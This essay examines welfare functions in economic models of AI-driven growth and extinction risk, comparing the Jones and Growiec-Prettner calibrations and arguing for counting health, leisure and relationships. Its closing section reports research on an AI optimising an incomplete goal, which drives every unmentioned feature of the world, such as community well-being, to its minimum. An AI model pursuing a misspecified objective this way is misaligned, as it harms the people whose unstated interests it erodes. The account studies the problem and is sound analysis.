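# What the welfare function in models of AI-driven growth should contain: consumption, health, longer life, leisure and time

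## What is a welfare function, and why do models of AI and growth need one?

A welfare function is a formula that gives each possible future a number for how good it is for the people who live in it. Economists have used welfare functions since the 1920s to ask how much a country should save, and later to ask how much it should spend on limiting climate change. Some now use them to ask how fast to deploy advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might make everyone far richer but might also kill everyone.

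Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise the growth of consumption (the goods and services people buy and use) from 2% a year to 10%. Over 40 years, 10% growth multiplies incomes more than 50-fold, whereas US income per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). Jones also assumes a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction for each year of such growth, and admits that these values are "completely made up". Nobody has much better estimates, and the expert guesses at the overall chance of extinction listed in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) run from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk). Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of extinction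 a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, without choosing among these guesses.

That question has no answer until someone says how much better the rich future is. Take the simplest case, in which society either leaves AI alone or deploys it and immediately runs a one-time chance δ of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, deployment has the higher expected welfare as long as

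(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The highest acceptable chance, the risk threshold δ*, is therefore 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. If the AI future is twice as good as the ordinary one, δ* is 50%, and if it is 5% better, δ* is a little under 5%. We can't work out how much better it would be from income alone. After 40 years the fast-growing economy would be about 25 times as rich as the slow-growing one, but that doesn't mean life in it would be 25 times as good.

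### One year of one life

The welfare function is built from flow utility, a number for how good a person's life is at a given moment, with death set at zero. A year at 7 is better than a year at 6, and ten years at 6 add up to 60. A year below zero would be worse than not being alive.

Doubling every utility would change no decision, since only ratios matter, but raising or lowering the utility of being alive relative to death can change decisions. Suppose flow utility is permanently 6 without AI and 7 with it, and death is zero. The threshold, meaning the highest risk of death worth accepting to get AI, is then 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If we add 10 to both utilities and leave death at zero, the gain from AI is still one unit, but there is more to lose, so the threshold drops to 1 − 16/17, or about 6%.

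In the standard models, only consumption raises a person's welfare, and each further dollar raises it less than the one before. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey illustrated this in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) with an invented scale of utility for family incomes. Raising income from £150 a year to £200 added one unit of utility. Raising it from £2,000 to £5,000 also added one unit, so the same gain took sixty times as much extra income. The scale stopped at £5,000, where utility reached a level Ramsey called "Bliss".

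Curvature, written γ, measures how fast this decline happens. Under the formula that most growth economists use, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. (Growiec and Prettner write θ for the same parameter.) The formula is called CRRA, for "constant relative risk aversion", because γ also determines how a person feels about gambling a given share of their consumption. With γ = 1, a person is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would permanently either halve or double their consumption. With γ = 2, they would refuse the toss even if the prize for winning were any finite amount, however large.

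Jones writes the formula as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1,

where c is consumption per person, with today's US average set at 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

The problem makes no sense without the constant ū. If ū is left out and γ = 2, the formula reduces to −1/c. An average American today then has a flow utility of −1, someone ten times as rich has −0.1, and someone infinitely rich has zero, the same as a dead person. A planner using that formula would prefer extinction to survival. Adding a large enough ū gives ordinary life a higher utility than death.

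Economists who study saving could mostly ignore the constant term in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that adding a constant to utility doesn't change the recommendations of Ramsey's theory, because people exist at every date whatever the country saves. But when a choice can end everyone's life, the recommendations depend heavily on the constant.

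When γ is above 1, ū is also the utility ceiling, the upper limit on flow utility from consumption. The second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never reaches it. When γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, though it rises slowly.

### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate ū from how people trade money against small risks of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* describes the method. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and they could expect one fewer death among them. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is different from what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

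Jones starts from the same round figure of $10 million, for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. (The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year.) The rest is division:

- $10 million over 40 years is $250,000 for each year of life.
- Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year.
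- $250,000 divided by $40,000 is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

This is v, the value to a person of a year of life, measured in years of that person's own consumption. The division weights all 40 years equally, without discounting later ones.

The claim that a year of life could be worth six times what a person consumes in it describes small trades. It doesn't mean that anyone would hand over six years' consumption for one more year. If a year is worth $250,000, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year is worth $250. People give up their least useful dollars in such trades. The first few thousand dollars of a year's spending keep a person fed and housed, while the last few hundred might go on a nicer hotel. Valuing the whole year in those last dollars gives a large number. If every dollar mattered equally, and a life with no consumption counted the same as death, the ratio v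 would be exactly 1.

In symbols, v = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c then converts dollars into years of consumption. With consumption at 1, u′(c) is also 1, so flow utility today must equal 6. This means ū is 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3.

The table shows how extra consumption then affects a person's welfare. Its entries follow from Jones's formula and calibration, though Jones does not publish them.

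| Consumption (today = 1) | Flow utility, γ = 1 | Flow utility, γ = 2 | Flow utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 50 | 9.91 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 1, a person fifty times as rich has a life about 65% better than today's. With γ = 2, it is 16% better, and the first doubling of consumption brings half of all the improvement that consumption could ever bring. Doubling consumption at γ = 2 also raises v, the value of a year of life, from 6 to 13, because the year is slightly better and an extra dollar adds much less to welfare. On this account, richer people should be less willing to risk their lives.

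### Adding up people and years

Welfare functions usually combine people and years by adding up everyone's flow utility, with later years counting for less. The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less. In Ramsey's example, an enjoyment counts half as much if it comes a hundred years later and a quarter as much after two hundred, which is a rate of about 0.7% a year. At 2% a year, an enjoyment a century away would count for about 14% as much as one today.

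Ramsey worked out what such discounting implies while calling it "ethically indefensible", and economists and philosophers have argued about it ever since. But even someone who gives every generation equal weight has a reason to count later years for less, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the yearly chance of extinction enters the sum exactly like a discount rate. If that chance is 1% a year, life a century from now gets 37% of the weight of life today, the same as under a 1% rate of impatience.

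Individual deaths enter in a similar way. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years; at 0.5% it would be 200. A single rate is a simplification, because real death rates climb steeply with age. Deaths reduce the number of people whose utility is counted, and births increase it. Jones therefore uses an effective discount rate equal to impatience minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate, which comes to 2% a year in the baseline. At that rate, if every future year were as good as this one, the entire future would count as much as 50 undiscounted years.

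Put together, welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt,

where N(t) is the number of people alive at time t. In words: take how good life is for each person at each moment, multiply by the number of people, scale it down for distance in time, and add it all up. Growiec and Prettner's version has the probability that humanity still exists in the place of N(t), but otherwise the structure is the same.

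### How consumption came to stand alone

Consumption is the only input to u, so nothing else can make a year of life better or worse. Length of life still affects W through the number of people alive. We call this a consumption-only function.

Ramsey's original welfare function was the utility of consumption minus the disutility of labour, so the first formula in this tradition already had a place for leisure. Later economists dropped labour to simplify the mathematics. Neither David Cass nor Tjalling Koopmans, who revived Ramsey's problem in the 1960s, presented the result as a full account of a good life. Cass, then a doctoral student at Stanford who had not yet come across Ramsey's paper, set out to maximise "the total of the discounted utility of per capita consumption". Spear and Young's history, *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, quotes Cass's 1965 thesis as saying that it avoids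 "other, possibly conflicting, objectives". In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a 1963 Vatican conference, Koopmans added up the utility of consumption per worker over time, giving the reason as "mathematical simplicity" and conceding that it came "at some cost" in realism.

The simplification suited their question. A planner deciding how much to save can hold health, working hours and family life fixed, since the choice is between consuming now and later. It is much less clear that the simplification suits AI. A technology powerful enough to raise growth to 10% a year might also cure diseases, shorten the working week, or leave people with no work that anyone needs them to do. In a consumption-only function, these changes can affect how good a year of life is only through what people consume.

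Koopmans also thought the problem of growth was too unfamiliar for anyone to settle on a welfare function in advance. He preferred to run "logical experiments", which meant trying different functions on a simple model, seeing what each one implies, and only then deciding which to believe. One can do the same for AI with a broader function that includes goods such as health or leisure. The questions are which goods belong in it, and how much adding them changes the risk threshold and the best time to deploy AI. Jones finds that at γ = 2, the threshold rises from about 5% to 29% if AI halves mortality as well as speeding up growth.

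## How much extinction risk does a consumption-only function accept?

The 5% threshold holds when γ is 2 and AI's only benefit is faster growth. Other consumption-only functions using the same formula give thresholds from about 0.001% to more than 90%. Most of this spread comes from the choice of the curvature of utility and of v, the value of a year of life. The choice of v matters at least as much as the curvature.

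### How long to leave AI running

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while AI runs, so after T years it has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year of running AI also carries an extinction risk of δ, so humanity survives all T years with probability e^(−δT).

Jones then makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T and runs the whole risk immediately, and if people survive, they consume c₀e^(gT) every year from then on. The best T is the one that maximises

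e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate would multiply this by the same number for every T, so they make no difference to the choice.

To find the best T, suppose society has already had some years of AI and is thinking about one more. The extra year brings a chance δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility. The year is worth having if the gain is larger than the cost. Dividing both by c × u′(c) converts them into years of consumption and leaves a very short rule: keep using AI until

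v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, and v is at today's value of 6. For each future year of a person's life, a 1% chance of losing that year is as bad as losing 6% of its consumption, while another year of AI growth adds 10%. So society should start. As people get richer, v rises, and once it reaches 10, the loss from the next year of AI equals the gain. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the risk from even the first year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%, so society should never start. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year for every γ, because every version of the function starts from v = 6.

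Curvature determines how rich people have to get before v reaches 10. With γ = 1, v is 6 + log c, which rises very slowly. With γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, and with γ = 3 it is 6.5c² − 0.5. Setting each of these equal to 10 gives Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year. (Jones doesn't report the last column, which follows from the same formulas.)

| γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk | Gain in expected welfare over never starting |
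|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0.7% |

A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make people 55 times richer if they survive. That is roughly the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. With γ = 2, the planner stops taking the risk once people are 57% richer, and expected welfare rises by only just over 1%.

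The 33% is the extinction risk at the log-utility planner's best stopping point, but this planner would accept a higher risk. If the only choices were 90 years of AI or none, the planner would choose the 90 years, with a 59% chance of extinction (computed here).

Making AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction, because the planner then runs AI for longer to get more growth. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the log-utility planner runs AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. With γ = 2, the same improvement raises the total risk only from 4.4% to 5.3% (also computed here), because extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer.

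The rule's answer also depends on income. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk is 2% a year, so that someone on the average US income should refuse AI altogether. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of only 2.5 and should accept about five years of AI. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse AI even if the risk is 1% a year. Jones argues more generally that the poor have more to gain from growth and therefore more reason to accept the risk. A model with one representative person leaves out these differences.

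The simple model makes AI look better than it should in one respect, because it assumes that the economy doesn't grow at all without AI. Suppose instead that consumption grows at 2% a year whenever AI is off, and that growth and risk unfold year by year. A year of AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have been richer even without AI. With a risk of 1% a year and Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, the log-utility planner now stops using AI after 10 years rather than 40, at a total risk of about 10%. With γ = 2 or γ = 3, the planner never starts using it (computed here). So the few years of AI in the lower rows of the table depend on the assumption that the economy wouldn't grow without it.

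### A one-time risk

Jones's second model does include ordinary growth, and it is closer to how people usually talk about extinction risk. If society doesn't deploy AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. If it does, consumption grows at 10% a year for ever, but there is a single chance δ of extinction on the day of deployment. As before, the threshold δ* is 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI), where U is total discounted welfare. For now, mortality is 1% a year in both cases, so AI affects only growth and the chance of extinction.

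The case of γ = 2 takes only a few lines. Flow utility is 7 − 1/c, so people always fall short of the ceiling of 7 by 1/c. If everyone lived at the ceiling for ever, welfare per person would be 7/0.02, or 350. From this we subtract the discounted sum of all the future shortfalls. Without AI, the shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year, and its discounted sum is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. With AI it shrinks by 10% a year, and the sum is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3. This gives

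U(no AI) = 350 − 25 = 325,

U(AI) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Jones also works out the threshold for a singularity, an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich on the first day.

| γ | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because the most it can do is remove the shortfall of 25, which is 7.1% of the maximum of 350. The average American already has a flow utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so only a seventh of the ceiling is left to gain. Ordinary growth of 2% would eventually close that gap anyway, and after discounting it delivers half of what is left. AI can add only the other half, and half of a seventh is about 7.1%. With γ = 3, the same reasoning gives a third of a thirteenth, or 2.6%.

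Growth of 10% captures two-thirds of that benefit. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that such growth would be "just as good as a singularity", since everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. This is roughly true when γ is 2 or 3, but not near log utility, where going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the threshold from 35% to 93%.

The 93% shouldn't be taken very seriously. With γ = 1.01, flow utility has a ceiling of 106, compared with 6 today. To get halfway from 6 to 106, consumption would have to double a hundred times, to about 10³⁰ times its present level (computed here). Nearly all of the supposed benefit therefore comes from quantities of goods that no economy could produce. When γ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that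 economists usually work with γ above 1.

Someone who cares more about the distant future should accept less risk for a singularity. If the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the threshold drops from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. The threshold approaches zero as the discount rate does, because more of the value at stake lies in centuries when ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling.

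### Why Growiec and Prettner are so much stricter

Growiec and Prettner also ask how large a one-time extinction risk is acceptable, but their AI is far more productive. In their baseline, it raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic based on earlier empirical work. The highest acceptable risk is only 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper has 0.0028%, but that is a misprint, since the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction and the discussion gives 0.28%.) Jones's model, with the same γ and growth of only 10%, would allow a risk of about 10% (computed here).

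They also find that even if AI were certain to cause extinction, it would still be worth it as long as extinction came no sooner than year 196. This is nearly the same result in another form. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after year 196 carry 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of them for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

With log utility, the same planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years. With γ = 0.7, welfare with AI is infinite, so the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner take these low curvatures seriously because a few leaders of AI companies might make the decision, and their careers suggest that they mind risk less than most people do. Their tolerance for risk may help predict who will take the gamble, but it is no reason to think that the gamble is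 good for everybody else.

A planner who accepts a risk may still give up a lot to remove it. Even with log utility, the planner who would accept a 45% risk rather than go without AI would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk.

Neither the growth rates nor the discount rate can explain why the baseline threshold is so low. The explanation is the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner don't set a constant like Jones's ū to match what people pay for safety. Their flow utility is

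u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is zero when C = 1. They interpret C as consumption divided by the minimum that a person needs to survive. How good life is today, relative to death, then depends entirely on how many times that minimum people consume.

By this report's calculation, a starting consumption level of 47,000 reproduces the published thresholds for γ = 1, 1.5 and 2. With γ = 1.5, flow utility is 2 − 2/√C, so its ceiling is 2, and staying at that ceiling forever is worth 2/0.03, or 66.67. Discounted lifetime utility falls short of this by only 0.238 without AI and 0.051 with it. The threshold is therefore 1 − 66.43/66.62, or 0.28%, as published.

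At that starting level, v is about 432 when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2, compared with 6 in Jones. With consumption of $40,000 a year, a v of 432 makes a year of life worth about $17 million. Over Jones's 40 years, the value of a statistical life is then roughly $690 million, compared with the $10 million that Jones starts from. People who now pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying would have to be willing to pay about $6,900.

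The starting level of 47,000 is most likely US consumption per person in dollars, which was $46,576 in early 2024, in 2017 prices, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita*. If the starting level is in dollars, the minimum needed for survival, where C = 1, is one dollar a year.

Growiec and Prettner point out that dividing by subsistence makes the results independent of the unit of measurement, but if the divisor is a dollar rather than actual subsistence, the unit matters a great deal. Setting subsistence at $1,000 a year instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise the threshold from 0.28% to about 9% (computed here).

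The next table keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only v. The second and fourth columns are computed here.

| γ | v implied by Growiec and Prettner's calibration | Their threshold | Threshold if v were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

In their formula, raising the curvature, γ, also raises v enormously. An earlier presentation from February 2026, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), used γ = 2 as the baseline and reported a threshold of one in a hundred thousand. By April the baseline was 1.5, and the threshold was about 240 times higher. If v had stayed at 6, the same change in γ would only have doubled the threshold.

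The value of life relative to consumption, v, matters at least as much as which goods the welfare function includes. Reducing v from 432 to 6 multiplies the baseline threshold by more than fifty. In Jones's paper, the extra good with the largest effect is a halving of mortality, which raises the threshold at γ = 2 about sixfold when added to the benefits of AI.

At a lower v, these numbers do not support Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone should develop it, because a threshold of 8% or 16% allows far more risk than that. Their case for spending more on safety holds up much better. With v at 6 and log utility, the planner would still give up about 80% of consumption each year to remove a 10% chance of extinction (computed here).

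### Where Jones's calibration fails

Jones's v has the advantage of being based on what people pay to avoid danger, but the resulting function gives badly wrong results for the poor. With γ = 2, flow utility falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. By Jones's comparison, people in the least developed countries consume roughly a fiftieth of the US average. Their flow utility would be −43, which, taken literally, means they would be better off dead.

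Jones knows that the formula can't be right at very low incomes. As the economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out, a year of life should never be worth less to a person than what they consume in it, since they would lose that consumption anyway if they died. With γ = 2, the formula breaks this rule below about $11,400 a year, where v is less than 1.

The formula has only one constant to match both what Americans pay for small reductions in risk and how little a person can consume and still have a life worth living. If subsistence is a dollar a year, almost every life is worth living, but a year of life is then worth about seventy times too much at γ = 1.5. Jones's choice seems better for the decisions in these models. Average consumption starts at the present US level and rises from there, so the function has to be right at and above that level. With that choice, though, the function would be a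 poor guide to the interests of people who live on a few dollars a day, who have the most to gain from growth.

The figure v may not apply to extinction, because it comes from small risks that people run separately. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that thresholds might then be lower. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to risks they all share than to equally large risks that each person faces alone, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more averse. If extinction were twice as bad as all the individual deaths added together, the one-time thresholds would halve, and Jones's 4.9% would become 2.4% (computed here).

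## What is the case for counting only consumption, and what is the case against?

Nobody in this debate argues that people care only about consumption. Jones adds longer life as a second benefit of AI, and Growiec and Prettner call GDP per person an imperfect proxy for human flourishing. Both papers still use a welfare function that counts only consumption, and there are good reasons for doing so.

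### The case for

In these models, consumption means whatever people spend their money on, including medicine, piano lessons, a flat near friends and flights to see their parents. If each person spends a sum c in the way that is best for them, u(c) measures how good a life that sum can buy. Economists call this indirect utility. If someone's income doubles and they spend the whole increase on a better surgeon and a shorter commute rather than on more objects, u(c) still includes the benefit.

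Counting only consumption has two practical advantages. First, governments already measure consumption, in units that economists can compare across people and decades, and nobody publishes a similar series for friendship. Second, the modeller doesn't have to decide what is good for anyone. If one person spends a pay rise on a garden and another spends the same amount on concerts, both count equally. A planner who gave music its own weight would impose that weight on people who don't like music.

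The constant ū provides a less obvious argument. Jones sets it from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying, and somebody who dies loses much more than future shopping. They also lose their health, their children, their friends and their free afternoons. What they would pay to stay alive reflects all of this. With γ = 2, we could write flow utility as

u = k + h − 1/c,

where h is the contribution of everything that money doesn't buy, and k is whatever is left of the constant. What people pay for safety tells us only that k + h = 7. Friends and family might account for one of those seven units or for four. As long as h never changes, the split makes no difference to any decision.

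Adding a term for relationships without adjusting ū would therefore be a mistake. Suppose a modeller adds two units for relationships and leaves ū at 7. Flow utility today rises to 8, which makes a year of life worth eight years of consumption, although the evidence supported six. The risk threshold for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 3.8% (computed here), even though the modeller has learned nothing new about AI or people.

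Health can be counted twice in another way. US consumption figures include medical care, and part of the value of an extra dollar is the treatment it can buy. If people in a model become fifty times richer, and the model then adds the health they gain by spending some of that money on doctors, it counts the same benefit as both consumption and health.

Finally, the modeller has to estimate how much each added good matters relative to consumption and how AI would change it. Nobody knows either number well, and small differences matter because the gain from consumption is small when γ is 2. If AI permanently lowered the value of everything besides consumption by a third of a unit, or about 6% of today's flow utility, the loss would cancel the benefit of 10% growth. A gain of the same size would nearly double the threshold, from 4.9% to 9.3% (both computed here). A modeller who already likes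 or dislikes AI can easily choose estimates that produce a change of this size.

### The constant never changes

Using ū to stand for health, leisure and relationships keeps them at today's level for ever. That was fine when the question was how much a country should save. But leaving h out of a model of AI amounts to forecasting that the technology will transform the economy without changing anything that money can't buy, which is hard to believe if it raises growth to 10% a year.

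The utility ceiling, which is 7 when γ is 2, is therefore the value of a life with unlimited goods but today's diseases, friendships and 24-hour day, rather than the most a life could ever be worth. Better health could raise the value above 7. A life with unlimited goods and no friends could be below 6, which would make it worse than an average American life now.

The point about indirect utility has a similar limit, since u(c) describes the best life that money can buy from what is on sale today. Nobody can now buy a life expectancy of 200 years, so when Jones supposes that AI halves mortality, most of that gain can't already be included in the utility of consumption.

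Double counting is a real danger, but it's avoidable. To add a good that ū already contains, leave ū alone and add only the change from today:

u = 7 + (h later − h today) − 1/c.

If nothing changes, this is the same as Jones's formula. Overlap with consumption is no reason to leave health out, because the modeller can either count only the health improvements that the extra spending in the model wouldn't have bought anyway, or take medical spending out of consumption and count all of health separately.

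The worry that modellers will pick convenient numbers is harder to answer. Leaving out other goods doesn't remove it, since modellers already have plenty of freedom in choosing γ and v, but each extra good adds two more numbers to argue about. The best a modeller can do is show how the result changes with each number, much as Koopmans recommended for models of saving.

### Goods that nobody can buy

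The appeal to people's own choices supports a broader welfare function at least as well as a narrow one. Suppose someone turns down a better-paid job in another city to stay near their parents. They judge their life to be better for it, but a function that counts only consumption includes only the lost salary. People often make similar choices about working hours, children and where to live. Respecting those choices means counting the things for which people give up consumption.

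Individuals can't buy certain other goods for themselves, such as clean air, peace, or a society in which other people need their work. If AI changed one of these for everybody, no one could use a larger income to buy back the old situation, and we could learn little from people's spending about what they had lost.

### Why growth makes other goods matter more

Even if AI didn't change the amount of any of these goods, growth would raise their value relative to consumption. Economists worked this out for the environment. Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, replaced the usual single good with two: ordinary consumption, C, and environmental quality, E. People can partly make up for less of one with more of the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. If E were for sale and σ were 0.5, a 1% rise in the price of E relative to C would reduce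 purchases of E relative to C by only 0.5%.

The relative price of E then rises each year by

(growth of C − growth of E)/σ.

If consumption grows by 2.5% a year, E doesn't grow, and σ is 0.5, the price of E relative to consumption rises by 5% a year. Hoel and Sterner start with E making up 10% of the total value of what people enjoy. Its share rises to 50% after 90 years and 90% after 180.

With these numbers, halving E today would be as bad as losing 10% of consumption. Once people are nine times as rich, it would be as bad as losing half their consumption, and once they are 81 times as rich, 90% of it. At AI growth of 10% a year, that would take about 22 and 44 years (computed here). This happens because extra consumption becomes worth very little relative to E, even if E is no more enjoyable than before.

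In Jones's function, the value of life, v, already rises as people get richer. It would be strange to accept this for the length of life but reject it for the company, health and free time that make people want to go on living.

Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, suppose that about 5% of people employed maids a century or two ago. Average incomes have risen enormously since then, but the share of people with maids hasn't, because maids' wages have risen at least as fast. Food would also become more expensive relative to other goods if a disaster made it scarce. Losing half the world's harvest would cost far more than half of what farming now contributes to GDP, since people would give up almost anything else to eat.

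They also tested how much this matters for policy, using DICE, a model of the economy and the climate built by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, a dollar of extra consumption normally makes up fully for a dollar of environmental damage. With that assumption and a high discount rate, the recommended policy let carbon dioxide rise above 600 parts per million by the end of the century, with eventual warming of more than 3.5°C. Sterner and Persson kept the high discount rate but moved the damage that markets don't price to a separate environmental good, with a 10% share and σ = 0.5. The recommended concentration in 2100 fell to about 450 parts per million, and warming stayed close to 2°C. Adding this good changed the recommended policy about as much as switching to the disputed, very low discount rate of the British government's *Stern Review*.

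The same experiment also supports the other side. When Sterner and Persson raised the environment's share from 10% to 20%, recommended emissions reached zero by 2075. When they raised σ from 0.5 to 1, the effect of relative prices almost disappeared. They concede that σ is hard to estimate for goods as broad as these. Adding the environment to the welfare function can therefore change the results a lot or hardly at all, depending on two numbers that nobody knows well.

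The relative-price argument applies to whatever stays scarce, and with AI those goods may differ from the ones economists are used to. Machines might do housework or teach children very cheaply, which would make plentiful some services that were scarce throughout the twentieth century. They are much less likely to give anyone more of their own mother's attention, or to make the day longer than 24 hours.

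### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful for getting it. The usual example of something merely useful is wealth, as in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard classification, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit and divides theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues that this classification is too coarse, but it is detailed enough for this section.

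Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. On this view, consumption matters only through the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. A consumption-only function would be a good guide to welfare if happiness depended on spending in the way the formula assumes, and if nothing else had much effect on it. But chronic pain and loneliness can make people much less happy, and money often doesn't remove them.

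Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. This is the closest of the three theories to ordinary economics, since what people buy is good evidence of what they want. But people also want to be loved, to survive their illnesses and to see their children grow up, and their purchases are poor evidence about any of these. A desire theorist therefore has reason to count these things as well as consumption.

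According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Somebody has to write the list and choose the weights, so the complaint about imposing values on other people applies most strongly to these theories.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning the things people can do or be if they choose. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* include being well-nourished, getting married and travelling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, one of Sen's objections to judging lives by resources is that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same resources. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than their neighbour to get around the same city, and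 if the buses have no ramps, more money may not be enough. Capabilities also distinguish someone who could work but prefers not to from someone who would like to work but can't find anyone who needs them. A welfare function that counts only consumption treats these two people as identical if they consume the same amount.

For most practical purposes, we don't have to choose among these views. Good health, freedom from pain, close relationships and some control over one's own time are pleasant, and nearly everyone wants them. They also appear on most objective lists, and people need them to do almost anything else. All four views support adding such goods to the welfare function, and none treats consumption as the final aim.

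Theories of well-being may no longer agree once AI is very advanced. Suppose a machine could keep everyone drugged and content, or give them an artificial friend they couldn't tell from a human one. A hedonist could welcome either. A desire theorist would ask whether people had wanted a real friend, and an objective-list theorist who counts friendship itself as a good might see a serious loss. These disagreements rarely matter in hospital planning, but they could determine whether h rises or falls in a forecast of life after AI.

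### When the function becomes an AI's goal

So far, people have used the welfare function to compare futures, but someone might also build an AI to pursue such a function as its goal. Leaving out a good such as friendship would then be far more dangerous than the same omission in an economist's calculation, because a powerful AI might bring about a world with little friendship.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person can't describe everything they care about, so they give a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features. The robot then changes the world step by step until it has achieved that goal as fully as resources allow.

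Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature the goal includes, and so score higher, which means the process hadn't settled. The robot needn't be hostile to do this, because the resources are useful elsewhere and losing the missing features doesn't lower its score.

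One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1 (both totals computed here, with zero as the lowest level). Total value rises at first because the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, so designers who checked only the early results would think they had chosen a good goal.

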